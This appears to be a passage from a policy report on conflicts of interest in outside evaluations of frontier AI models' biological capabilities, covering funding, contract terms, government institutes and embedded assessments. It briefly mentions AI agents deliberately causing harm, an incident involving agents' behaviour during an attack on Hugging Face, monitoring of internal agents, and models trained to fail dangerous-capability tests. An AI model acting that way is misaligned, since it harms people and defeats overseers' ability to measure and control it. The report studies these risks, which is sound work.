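Donors give outside evaluators the opposite incentive, to report danger. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, recommended $4 million over three years for SecureBio in November 2024, as part of its work on biosecurity and pandemics. The OpenAI Foundation's grant was more than four times as large. People who give because they fear an engineered pandemic may find a report of danger more persuasive than a report of safety, and an organisation that found no danger year after year would struggle to justify another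 grant.

Leicht also sees a political problem, because the funders behind many evaluators support policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Those groups are in effect campaigning for more work for their sister organisations. Leicht would prefer evaluators to be ordinary, less mission-driven businesses, while governments and civil society decide which tests to commission. But Leicht's own example shows that businesses have conflicts too. Dan Hendrycks helped to draft a Californian AI safety bill while he was involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. He later resolved the conflict, but the bill lost political support because of it.

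Funders sometimes pay for work that could weaken the case for concern. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant, made in March 2025, to measure how a group of experts working together would do on VCT. This fairer baseline would probably make AI models look less impressive, because experts should do better in a group than alone.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

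The best evidence on how payment affects outside inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

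Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left the other 240 to hire their auditors as before. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund. Factories in the old system paid 24,000 rupees on average, although an audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out properly.
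- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, engineers also made unannounced checks at factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare the findings of both groups of auditors with independent measurements.

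| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the particle limit, while independent engineers found that 59 per cent did. Many auditors probably did not take complete measurements, since their fee did not cover them. They wrote down a figure slightly below the limit, which let the factory pass without attracting attention.

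Nine auditing firms worked in both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reform. The difference therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the new system.

The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved. The proportion of readings within the limit hardly changed, perhaps because the regulator saved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. In 2015, the regulator issued new guidelines requiring random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network the study's authors belong to.

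The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers introduced it for everyone in the reformed system at once.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. AI evaluation differs from the Gujarat audits in several ways, some of them reassuring. The auditors were little-known firms competing on price, and their reports went to a regulator that barely read them. SecureBio, METR and Apollo Research publish under their own names and would lose much of their influence if someone caught them inventing a score. They also seldom declare a model to be above or below a threshold, so they rarely have a single number they could falsify to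 get a model under a limit.

A lenient AI evaluator would also be much harder to identify than an auditor who reported half the true pollution. An engineer could return to a factory chimney two weeks later and measure the same pollutant, but an outsider who wants to repeat an AI evaluation needs the developer's permission and the same model checkpoint. Even then, two honest evaluators can get different scores if they use different harnesses or numbers of attempts.

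Credit ratings may be a closer parallel, because rating a company's debt requires judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Researchers could in principle do a similar study of AI evaluators by comparing SecureBio's paid and unpaid assessments with a government institute's findings on the same models, because SecureBio discloses whether it received funding for each assessment. They would need many more assessments than one organisation produces in a year or two.

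Researchers could also check whether an unusual number of scores fall just below the thresholds, as they would if developers were steering results. The same pattern exposed the Gujarat auditors. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored just below the threshold on the Gryphon test, but OpenAI rated the model High anyway, so it gained nothing from falling short. System cards contain too few numerical thresholds to test for the pattern properly.

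Random assignment would be difficult with so few evaluators in biology. If only two or three organisations can do the work, drawing lots between them changes little, and the best-qualified one may lose. Central payment and independent repetition look more practical. Developers could pay into a common fund that someone else manages, and a second team could repeat part of the tests. If it checked one assessment in five at random, an evaluator that shaded five assessments would have a

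1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

chance of having at least one of them checked. The checks need to come with enough pay to do the job. In Gujarat, low fees made it unprofitable to take real measurements, and an AI evaluator that covers its own costs may likewise run fewer tests than the question requires.

The result that carries over best to capability evaluations is that the same auditors gave different accounts depending on who chose and paid them, despite strict rules on certification and rotation. Good character and a written conflict-of-interest policy are therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless someone outside the arrangement repeats some of the work.

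### FrontierMath: who paid for the questions

A dispute over a mathematics test shows how a funding arrangement can damage trust even if nobody has altered a result. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished problems from Epoch AI, the research organisation that later examined developers' biology evaluations. More than 60 mathematicians helped to write the test, which Epoch announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems, when the previous best was 2.0 per cent. In a revised version of its paper released the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support.

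*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and could not discuss the problems by email, and most believed that only Epoch would hold the answers, as The Decoder also reported. But OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. He said Epoch had made a mistake by not negotiating harder. He also wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's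 written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch's statement puts more of the blame on Epoch than Besiroglu's reply does. It says the agreement had allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't name the company. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the launch of o3. Nat McAleese, who worked at OpenAI, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

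Outsiders had no way to verify this. Besiroglu mentioned a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that Epoch was still developing it. He believed that OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. According to Epoch's statement, OpenAI would receive the 50 holdout problems but not their solutions. The AI critic Gary Marcus said that nobody should take OpenAI's results seriously unless the company was open about how it had used the information it held (Meyer, 2025).

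Epoch later tested the released o3 and got a score below OpenAI's headline figure. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) notes that the result matched a lower score that OpenAI had published in December. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290). The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. With so many differences, the gap does not show whether OpenAI trained on the answers.

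A developer that can see the answers to a mathematics test could use them to raise its model's score. On a dangerous-capability test, where the developer may want a low score, the same access would let it train the model to refuse or fail those particular questions. OpenAI's multiple-choice test from Gryphon was produced under the same kind of arrangement as FrontierMath. The important difference is that OpenAI has openly named Gryphon, so readers can take the relationship into account.

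Commenters on the LessWrong post also objected that a developer can use the questions to improve its models even if it keeps a promise not to train on them. It can run the test on many small experimental models to find out which changes raise the score. A contributor who meant to help warn the public about dangerous AI might then have helped to make it more capable. Biologists who write troubleshooting questions have the same reason to ask how a developer will use their questions, particularly if it also sells a model for laboratory research.

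## Contract, payment and publication terms

Epoch's contract with OpenAI stopped it from disclosing that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Contracts for dangerous-capability evaluations can likewise limit what an outside evaluator tells the public. With its November 2025 article on external testing, OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators. It calls them illustrative, so a particular evaluator may have negotiated different terms.

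### OpenAI's contract excerpts

Under one excerpted agreement, the outside evaluator (the "Supplier") may use its results for non-commercial research, teaching or academic publication. It must not reveal confidential information without OpenAI's prior written consent, and OpenAI must review and approve the text in writing before the evaluator publishes it. Evaluators own their results under some of the agreements, while under others OpenAI owns the results and licenses them back.

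OpenAI says in the article that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the contract excerpt does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds, set a deadline for its response or require it to give reasons for a refusal. Other clauses may do so, but OpenAI did not publish any. Without such clauses, a developer could delay an awkward report until after a launch without breaching the contract.

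The other Supplier excerpt defines confidential information as whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products and research, everything the evaluator produces, and the terms of the agreement itself. It excludes information that is already public, that the evaluator can show it had before, or that it received from someone entitled to share it. SecureBio's questions would presumably stay its own, because it wrote them before it saw the model, but the model's scores on them would be confidential. Since the terms are confidential, an evaluator may need permission to tell readers how much OpenAI paid it or how long it had access to the model.

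A model's public release loosens these restrictions only a little. The publication excerpt makes results from "Non-Public Models" confidential, and defines these as models, including "versions and snapshots", that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. Outside evaluators usually test a checkpoint, and OpenAI may change the model before launch, as it did with GPT-5.5. Read literally, the definition keeps results from that checkpoint confidential even after launch, because the public never received it. The definition applies even more clearly to a helpful-only model, which no developer of a closed model intends to release.

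The words "general public" also matter. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations, so the model probably still counted as non-public while they used it. GPT-Rosalind-6 is available only to organisations that OpenAI approves, so it might never count as public.

The third excerpt refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" instead of a Supplier, and may come from a different kind of agreement. Its terms are more generous. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, though the model tested will be out of date within months. A researcher may publish results from the generally available version of a model non-commercially without OpenAI's approval, but the excerpt expressly excludes results from versions that OpenAI did not release. The researcher may also disclose what a law or court requires, after trying to limit the disclosure and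 giving OpenAI the chance to take part in the proceedings. The excerpt does not mention voluntary warnings to a regulator.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's principles

Outside evaluators have begun to set their own terms. SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum and helped write the group's standard, AEF-1. It describes the standard under five headings: sufficient access and resources, conflicts of interest, autonomy in the analysis, transparent methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio's account combines examples from the standard with its own ways of meeting them, so other members may have promised less.

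SecureBio promises to keep control of its methods, its interpretation of the evidence and the writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, which SecureBio then removes, but they cannot have a result removed for being unfavourable. SecureBio decides for itself which biological details are too dangerous to publish, relying on the prompts marked for refusal in its BioTIER test or consulting academics, civil society and governments. If it removes anything, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

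SecureBio also promises to disclose whether it received funding, which versions of the model it tested and for how long. In future reports it will state which of its evaluations are private, which are shared with collaborators and which are public. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections if it finds a mistake or changes its mind.

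*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends a similar default of openness and says evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer. It lists three kinds of material that evaluators should consider withholding: datasets with dangerous content, attack methods that could help malicious users, and test questions that could leak into training data. The list omits developers' commercial secrets, which a developer would insist on adding before signing, because an evaluator with early access may learn about unreleased products or how the company trains its models.

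### Is a right of approval compatible with these promises?

OpenAI's right of approval is compatible with SecureBio's promises if OpenAI uses it only to protect real secrets and correct errors, but not if OpenAI uses it as broadly as the excerpts allow. SecureBio's rule lets a developer remove confidential business information but not an unfavourable result. Under the Supplier excerpts, the result itself is confidential information, so a developer could object to its publication without claiming that it reveals anything else.

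The promise about redaction also does not cover a developer that refuses to approve the report at all, and SecureBio's principles do not explain what it would do in that case. SecureBio may have a contract that rules out such a refusal, but its readers cannot tell.

A review for factual accuracy can also lead to disputes. If an evaluator gives the wrong date or describes the wrong checkpoint, the developer should be able to correct it. But whether a model gives "meaningful" help to an expert is a judgement, and a developer that disagrees with it may regard it as inaccurate. The evaluator should correct factual errors and keep its judgement, and the developer can publish a reply.

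OpenAI's recommendations for outside reports leave room for the same dispute. OpenAI wants them to describe the claim, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The recommendations do not cover who paid for the work or whether the evaluator was free to publish.

Developers can reasonably argue for keeping some control over publication. If any evaluator could publish whatever it liked, developers would probably give outsiders less access, starting with the helpful-only models that matter most. The terms therefore have to protect secrets without letting the developer control the conclusions.

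METR tried to achieve this in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside four companies would deliberately cause harm. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date, as notice and not for approval, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. METR also states in the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies had no further redacted information that was important to the report's conclusions.

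METR describes the limits of this arrangement. It removed some details that supported its main claims without qualifying the statement, apparently because it did not consider them important enough. It also acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with the companies, so it had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. So even under good terms, an evaluator has to be willing to argue with a company whose next model it hopes to test.

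### A worked case: the missing score

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model in April on a hard biological design task. The launch candidate mostly refuses and scores 10 per cent. A helpful-only version scores 80 per cent, well above any human expert. The developer releases the model to the general public on 1 May, and its system card reports the 10 per cent score but not the 80. The table shows when the evaluator could publish each score under each set of terms.

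| Terms | The 10 per cent | The 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Supplier excerpts | When the developer approves | When the developer approves |
| OpenAI's Researcher excerpt | From 1 May, if the candidate was identical to the released version | When the developer approves, or in April 2028 if the score is not a trade secret |
| SecureBio's principles | On 1 May, alongside the system card | On 1 May, without hazardous details |
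| Terms of METR's risk report | When the developer approves disclosure | When the developer approves disclosure; otherwise METR can note that it removed something important |

The 80 per cent result is more important than the low score because it shows what someone could obtain by defeating the safeguards, yet the OpenAI excerpts restrict it more. Under the Supplier excerpts, if the developer refused approval, the evaluator probably couldn't even say that the card omitted a result, since that would reveal confidential information. From 1 May the evaluator could test the public product as any customer can, but the product would refuse the task, so the test would only confirm the low score.

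SecureBio's principles would produce the best outcome for the public, but they bind only SecureBio and do not override a contract it has signed. An evaluator with such principles therefore needs to write them into the contract before it receives the model, while it can still turn down the work, because after the test it can only ask the developer to accept them.

Few people would be able to notice the omission. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, its capabilities and which developer made it. This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it leaves only a handful of people who could compare the results with the system card and object.

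A short addition to the contract would solve most of the problem. It would give the developer a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to remove the kinds of secrets listed in the contract. After that, the evaluator could publish from launch day onward. The evaluator could always say that the developer had blocked a result and whether that result would have changed its conclusion. It should also see the relevant part of the system card before release, so that it and the developer can settle any misunderstanding before either publishes.

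### What SecureBio's reports disclose

A milder case actually occurred with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's card left out SecureBio's scores on the knowledge tests and its findings about weak refusals, but SecureBio published both in its own report. The table compares SecureBio's promises with its online GPT-5.5 report and the online summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol report.

| Promise | GPT-5.5, online report | GPT-5.6 Sol, online summary |
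|---|---|---|
| Dates of access | 2 to 9 April 2026 | Not given |
| Versions tested | Two checkpoints with filters off | Several checkpoints with filters off, including a helpful-only version |
| Funding | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Control over methods | Not mentioned | SecureBio kept control; OpenAI suggested ways to elicit the best performance |
| Limits of the assessment | Frequent refusals on some tasks; no systematic attempt to defeat the safeguards | Refusal of the highest-level protein-design planning; little else |
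| Unfavourable findings | Some refusals contained part of the answer | The model refused only 66 per cent of high-risk prompts |

Neither page is complete. The GPT-5.5 report refers to an appendix with all the scores, but the online version includes only the part on protein-design tasks. The Sol summary refers readers to a technical report for the methods and remaining scores. SecureBio's statement of principles cites the Sol assessment as SecureBio's most recent, so the statement was probably not yet public when SecureBio reported on GPT-5.5. The gaps in the table are therefore not proof of a broken promise.

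The online report on the GPT-5.5 assessment does not disclose that OpenAI covered the costs, which is still a fault. SecureBio now promises to disclose funding in all public-facing reports, and many people will read only the summary. The report would need only one sentence about funding and one about dates.

In a footnote to the Sol summary, SecureBio says its results are for a checkpoint that "was stated to be" the representative launch candidate. It evidently relied on OpenAI for that information, which is another limit on its independence. An evaluator can check such a statement after launch by repeating some of its tests on the released model.

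Both documents do well on the more important promise, which is not to hide unfavourable findings. SecureBio even compared GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate with the much higher rate of the best systems. If the Supplier excerpts applied to this work, OpenAI must have approved a text that made its safeguards look weaker than those of other systems. That is real evidence of restraint, but published reports can't show how often a developer refuses approval, because the public never sees the reports it blocks.

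### Who pays the evaluator

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, though some decline. It pays either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, for example with API credits, and promises that no payment depends on the results. It says it pays because outside evaluation needs stable funding, which is true, particularly for small organisations that have to pay biologists for weeks of work.

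Disclosure matters more for SecureBio because it takes money for only some assessments, so a reader can't tell from its general policy whether the developer paid for a particular report.

METR has the strictest funding rule of the three. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, and states that it has never taken funding from AI companies. Its income comes from foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though this rule was once looser. In an undated post (*ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*), METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding.

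METR turns down even a small gift from a developer's employee, but it accepts what it calls significant free tokens from the developers themselves. It uses them for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Free use during an assessment is easy to defend, since only the developer can supply an unreleased model and charging for it would make the test more expensive. Using free tokens for other research is closer to accepting a donation, and Barnes listed it among the incentives that could affect METR's judgement. METR could publish the approximate value of the tokens each company provides, so that readers could judge for themselves.

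Refusing payment also does not let an evaluator set its own terms of access. METR's website lists 22 risk assessments and labels 19 of them partnerships with a company. METR did the other three without any company's involvement, and all three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights are public.

### A fund pooled among companies

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. This resembles the central payment in the Gujarat experiment. Each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

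Even a $10 million contribution would pay for five biological laboratory trials like the $1.9 million one with novices. But the formula would charge a developer that rents its computing power less than one that builds its own data centres, because renting involves less capital spending, even though its model might be just as dangerous. A charge based on the computing power used to train each model would follow the risk more closely.

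Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members of a new fund and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding the Forum's existing AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would run the new fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They argue that this structure would help with the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors pool resources. The fund would set minimum qualifications for evaluators and approve a range of methods. An evaluator that worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. Evaluators could report interference through the fund's protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

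Rotation, like random assignment, may be hard to arrange with so few biology evaluators. Sanctions are a bigger problem, because if the fund is voluntary, the obvious way to punish a company is to expel it, which would save it millions of dollars. A developer could also pay its share and still withhold the helpful-only version of its model or refuse to approve a report, since the fund by itself wouldn't give evaluators access to a model or the right to publish what they find.

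The fund could reduce these problems by requiring every contributing company to accept the same contract before joining. The contract would specify the minimum access evaluators get, the kinds of secrets a developer may remove, the time it has to remove them, and the evaluator's right to announce that a result is missing. Evaluators would no longer have to negotiate these terms separately with companies they rely on for future work, and a developer that wanted weaker terms would have to ask for them in front of its competitors.

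## Government evaluators, legal duties and evaluators inside companies

A common fund would still depend on developers agreeing to join it. A government can employ its own evaluators or pass a law that requires outside testing. Since September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

### What government institutes add

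Governments fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, so neither needs fees from the developers it tests. UK AISI argues that it is also independent in choosing which risks to examine. A state body also has national security expertise, and UK AISI notes that describing in detail how an attack might happen often requires very sensitive information about particular threats.

That information could improve the weakest part of many biology evaluations. Private question writers rely mostly on past cases, whereas a government may know what real groups have tried. But others cannot easily check a test based on secrets, so readers have to take the result on trust, as with the US institute's finding on GPT-5.5.

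AISI also set a long-term goal of attaching tests to each capability threshold and defining in advance which results would count as crossing it. When METR reviewed the tests on gpt-oss, it asked OpenAI to do the same. If a government institute defined the passing scores, a developer could not adjust them after seeing its results.

A government can also keep testing after a launch. AISI suggests retesting a model when its developer adds a tool or a major update, or when someone finds a better way to elicit its abilities. A developer's own evaluators mostly focus on the weeks before a release.

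Governments can also hold their own secret test questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. The data company Scale AI developed it with the US institute, and reviewers with doctorates checked the questions. The roughly 30 models Scale tested got about half the answers right, and the best scored about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that could serve a harmful purpose.

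With 600 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is about two percentage points, compared with five for SecureBio's 96-question World-Class Bio. Scale's head of policy argues that governments need tests of their own because models learn to do well on widely shared ones. But a private company also knows the questions here. To be sure they stayed secret, a government would have to control who at the company could see them and what else those people worked on.

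### Money and politics in the United States

The US institute, referred to as CAISI in earlier system cards, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report, puts the institute's annual budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio's Detection division was larger than the US institute's annual budget.

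CAISSI also lacks a permanent director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISSI's parent institute is now also its acting director. CAISSI has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. OpenAI had already called for more money and support for the centre.

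In October, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department, to which CAISSI belongs, had been difficult. On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

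Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought a closer tie to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Both could happen. The administration wants the United States to lead in AI, so it has its own reason to prefer mild findings about American models, even though no developer pays CAISSI. If the centre still published its results, outsiders could compare them with SecureBio's or AISI's and look for signs of interference.

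The government's access to unreleased models is also voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requesting early access from developers. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested period is a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. According to a consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump delayed signing the stricter version after industry objected.

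Even the shorter period, 30 days, would give most evaluators more time than they get now. It is about 21 working days, just over the 20 in the European code and far more than SecureBio had for GPT-5.5.

It is uncertain whether biology evaluators will benefit. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House completed a framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities under the order. But the White House did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, a group of advocates objected to this secrecy in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Test questions have to stay secret, but there is much less reason to hide which risks the government tests for, how long it has the model and what happens if it finds a problem.

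### Promises that leave the choice to the developer

Developers' safety frameworks also mention outside evaluation, but in cautious terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording. Anthropic's policy provides for evaluations "internally and by external parties as appropriate". Google DeepMind also includes external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises to work with outsiders "when available and feasible".

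A developer could release a model without any outside test and still keep these promises. Under OpenAI's wording, the developer largely determines what is feasible, though the wording sounds more objective because someone could in principle check whether an evaluator was available. For example, if the developer finishes a model two weeks before launch, there is no time for an outside uplift study, and if it doesn't share a helpful-only version, outside evaluators can't fully test the model's abilities.

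Some flexibility is justified. A company that releases a minor update should not have to repeat every test, and a rigid promise could force it to hire an unqualified evaluator when the qualified ones are busy. But a developer could allow for these cases by listing its exceptions in advance and explaining publicly each time it used one.

### What the legal texts require

A law can require outside involvement, such as a compliance audit, without requiring outsiders to test what a model can do. An auditor checks whether the developer did what the law or its own framework demands, so a developer could pass with a weak set of biology questions if its framework allowed them.

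| Text | Who has to follow it | Does it require outsiders to run capability tests? | Does it require outsiders to write them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | The company, by its own promise | Only when the company finds it appropriate or feasible | No |
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.5 | Companies that have signed the code | Yes, with exemptions | Not expressly |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No, but an outsider must audit compliance every year | No |
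| California SB 53, on internal use | Frontier developers | No, the developer summarises its own risk assessments | No |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Unclear, though it provides for an outside auditor | Unclear |

The European provision goes furthest. Companies that have signed the code must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", unless they qualify for one of the exemptions. But the clause concerns who conducts the evaluations, so an outsider who ran a question set the developer commissioned might satisfy it. That arrangement would catch mistakes in running the test but not a badly chosen set of questions.

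In biology, if "adequately qualified" means experience with dangerous pathogens as well as with AI models, only a few organisations can do the work. This strict reading protects quality but makes it harder for a developer to find an evaluator. Regulators will also want results they can check themselves, and the Commission has hired a group that includes SecureBio to build tests for its own use.

According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The developer must also hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Neither provision requires the developer to let an outsider test a model.

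Suppose a developer's framework promises outside biology tests "when available and feasible", but the developer gives no outside evaluator access before a launch because its schedule is too tight. An auditor in Illinois could find that the company had described its approach, as the law requires, and had not broken its promise. If the company had signed the European code, it would have to show that an exemption applied.

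An annual audit is still useful because the auditor can check whether the developer kept the specific commitments in its framework, such as having an outside evaluator test every new flagship model for at least 20 working days. But checking developers against their own commitments gives them a reason to commit to as little as possible. Legislators could prevent this by requiring each framework to specify which tests outsiders will run, on which version of the model and for how long.

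California's SB 53 is less demanding on this point. It requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months by default. This provision doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the developer's conclusions.

The White House accord has the least legal force of these texts. Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. These are standard parts of corporate auditing, which suggests that the auditor would mainly examine procedures. By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

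### Two assessments inside developers

An evaluator can check a developer's procedures much better from the inside. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators have much the same access to the developer's systems, staff and documents as employees do, usually in its offices. Charnock and colleagues describe two such assessments, both in 2026.

| | At Anthropic, March | At OpenAI, July and August |
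|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Trial of the method | Investigation of the attack on Hugging Face |
| Evaluators | One person from METR | METR and Redwood Research |
| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days, instead of the two originally planned |
| Subject | Part of the company's monitoring of its own AI agents | The agents' behaviour during the attack |
| Main limits | One evaluator and a narrow subject | No questions to the model involved and no direct access to infrastructure data |

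At Anthropic, the METR evaluator found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. METR considered one weakness very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so a test from outside would probably have missed it. The results show that a single outsider can find real faults in three weeks. Because the evaluator examined only some of the monitoring systems, we can't tell how many faults remained. METR's public report doesn't describe what METR could have done if Anthropic had refused to fix the faults.

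The investigation at OpenAI was more constrained. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The evaluators asked for a fuller set of transcripts, and OpenAI agreed to two extra visits when they wanted to clarify their findings. This flexibility improved the report, but it depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

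Their report explains its methods, the limits on their access and the significance of the redactions. But OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. A determined company could have used that right to remove most of the findings.

### The September commitments

After the year's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access. He promised the team desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under his proposal, the company could redact material that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'.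 Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Amodei's limits on redaction are much better than the terms of OpenAI's incident investigation. But the exception for commercially sensitive material needs a narrow definition, because almost any result from an unreleased model could affect sales.

These are still promises by chief executives, who can change their minds. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit the evaluators' access and drop their evaluations. Charnock and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with resident inspectors in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and a banking regulator keeps staff at the largest American banks. But those inspectors work for public authorities, and an evaluator who is at Anthropic by invitation may find it harder than they do to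 insist on seeing a document.

### What insiders could add to biology tests

Embedded assessments so far have had little to do with biology. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these assessments start with how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents can access, and whether the models behave as intended. They leave out tests of the final version before release, because evaluators usually only need to send the model questions remotely to run them.

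That is true of a knowledge test such as SecureBio's VCT. But several problems with biology evaluations come from what outsiders cannot see, and an evaluator inside the company could do something about them:

- **Leaked questions.** An embedded evaluator could search the training data for OpenAI's Gryphon questions and ask who has had access to them.
- **Retraining.** When a developer retrains a model to find out how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, an evaluator on site could examine the training runs and check whether the company had made a serious effort.
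- **Unpublished criteria.** An evaluator with access to dated documents could confirm that a developer had set its internal thresholds before the tests, without publishing them.
- **The version tested.** Someone inside could compare the files of the tested checkpoint with those of the launch candidate.

Embedding evaluators would also make it safer to share a helpful-only model with them. To use it remotely, they need passwords or keys that an attacker could steal. On site, they can work on the developer's own devices, and the developer can control what leaves the building.

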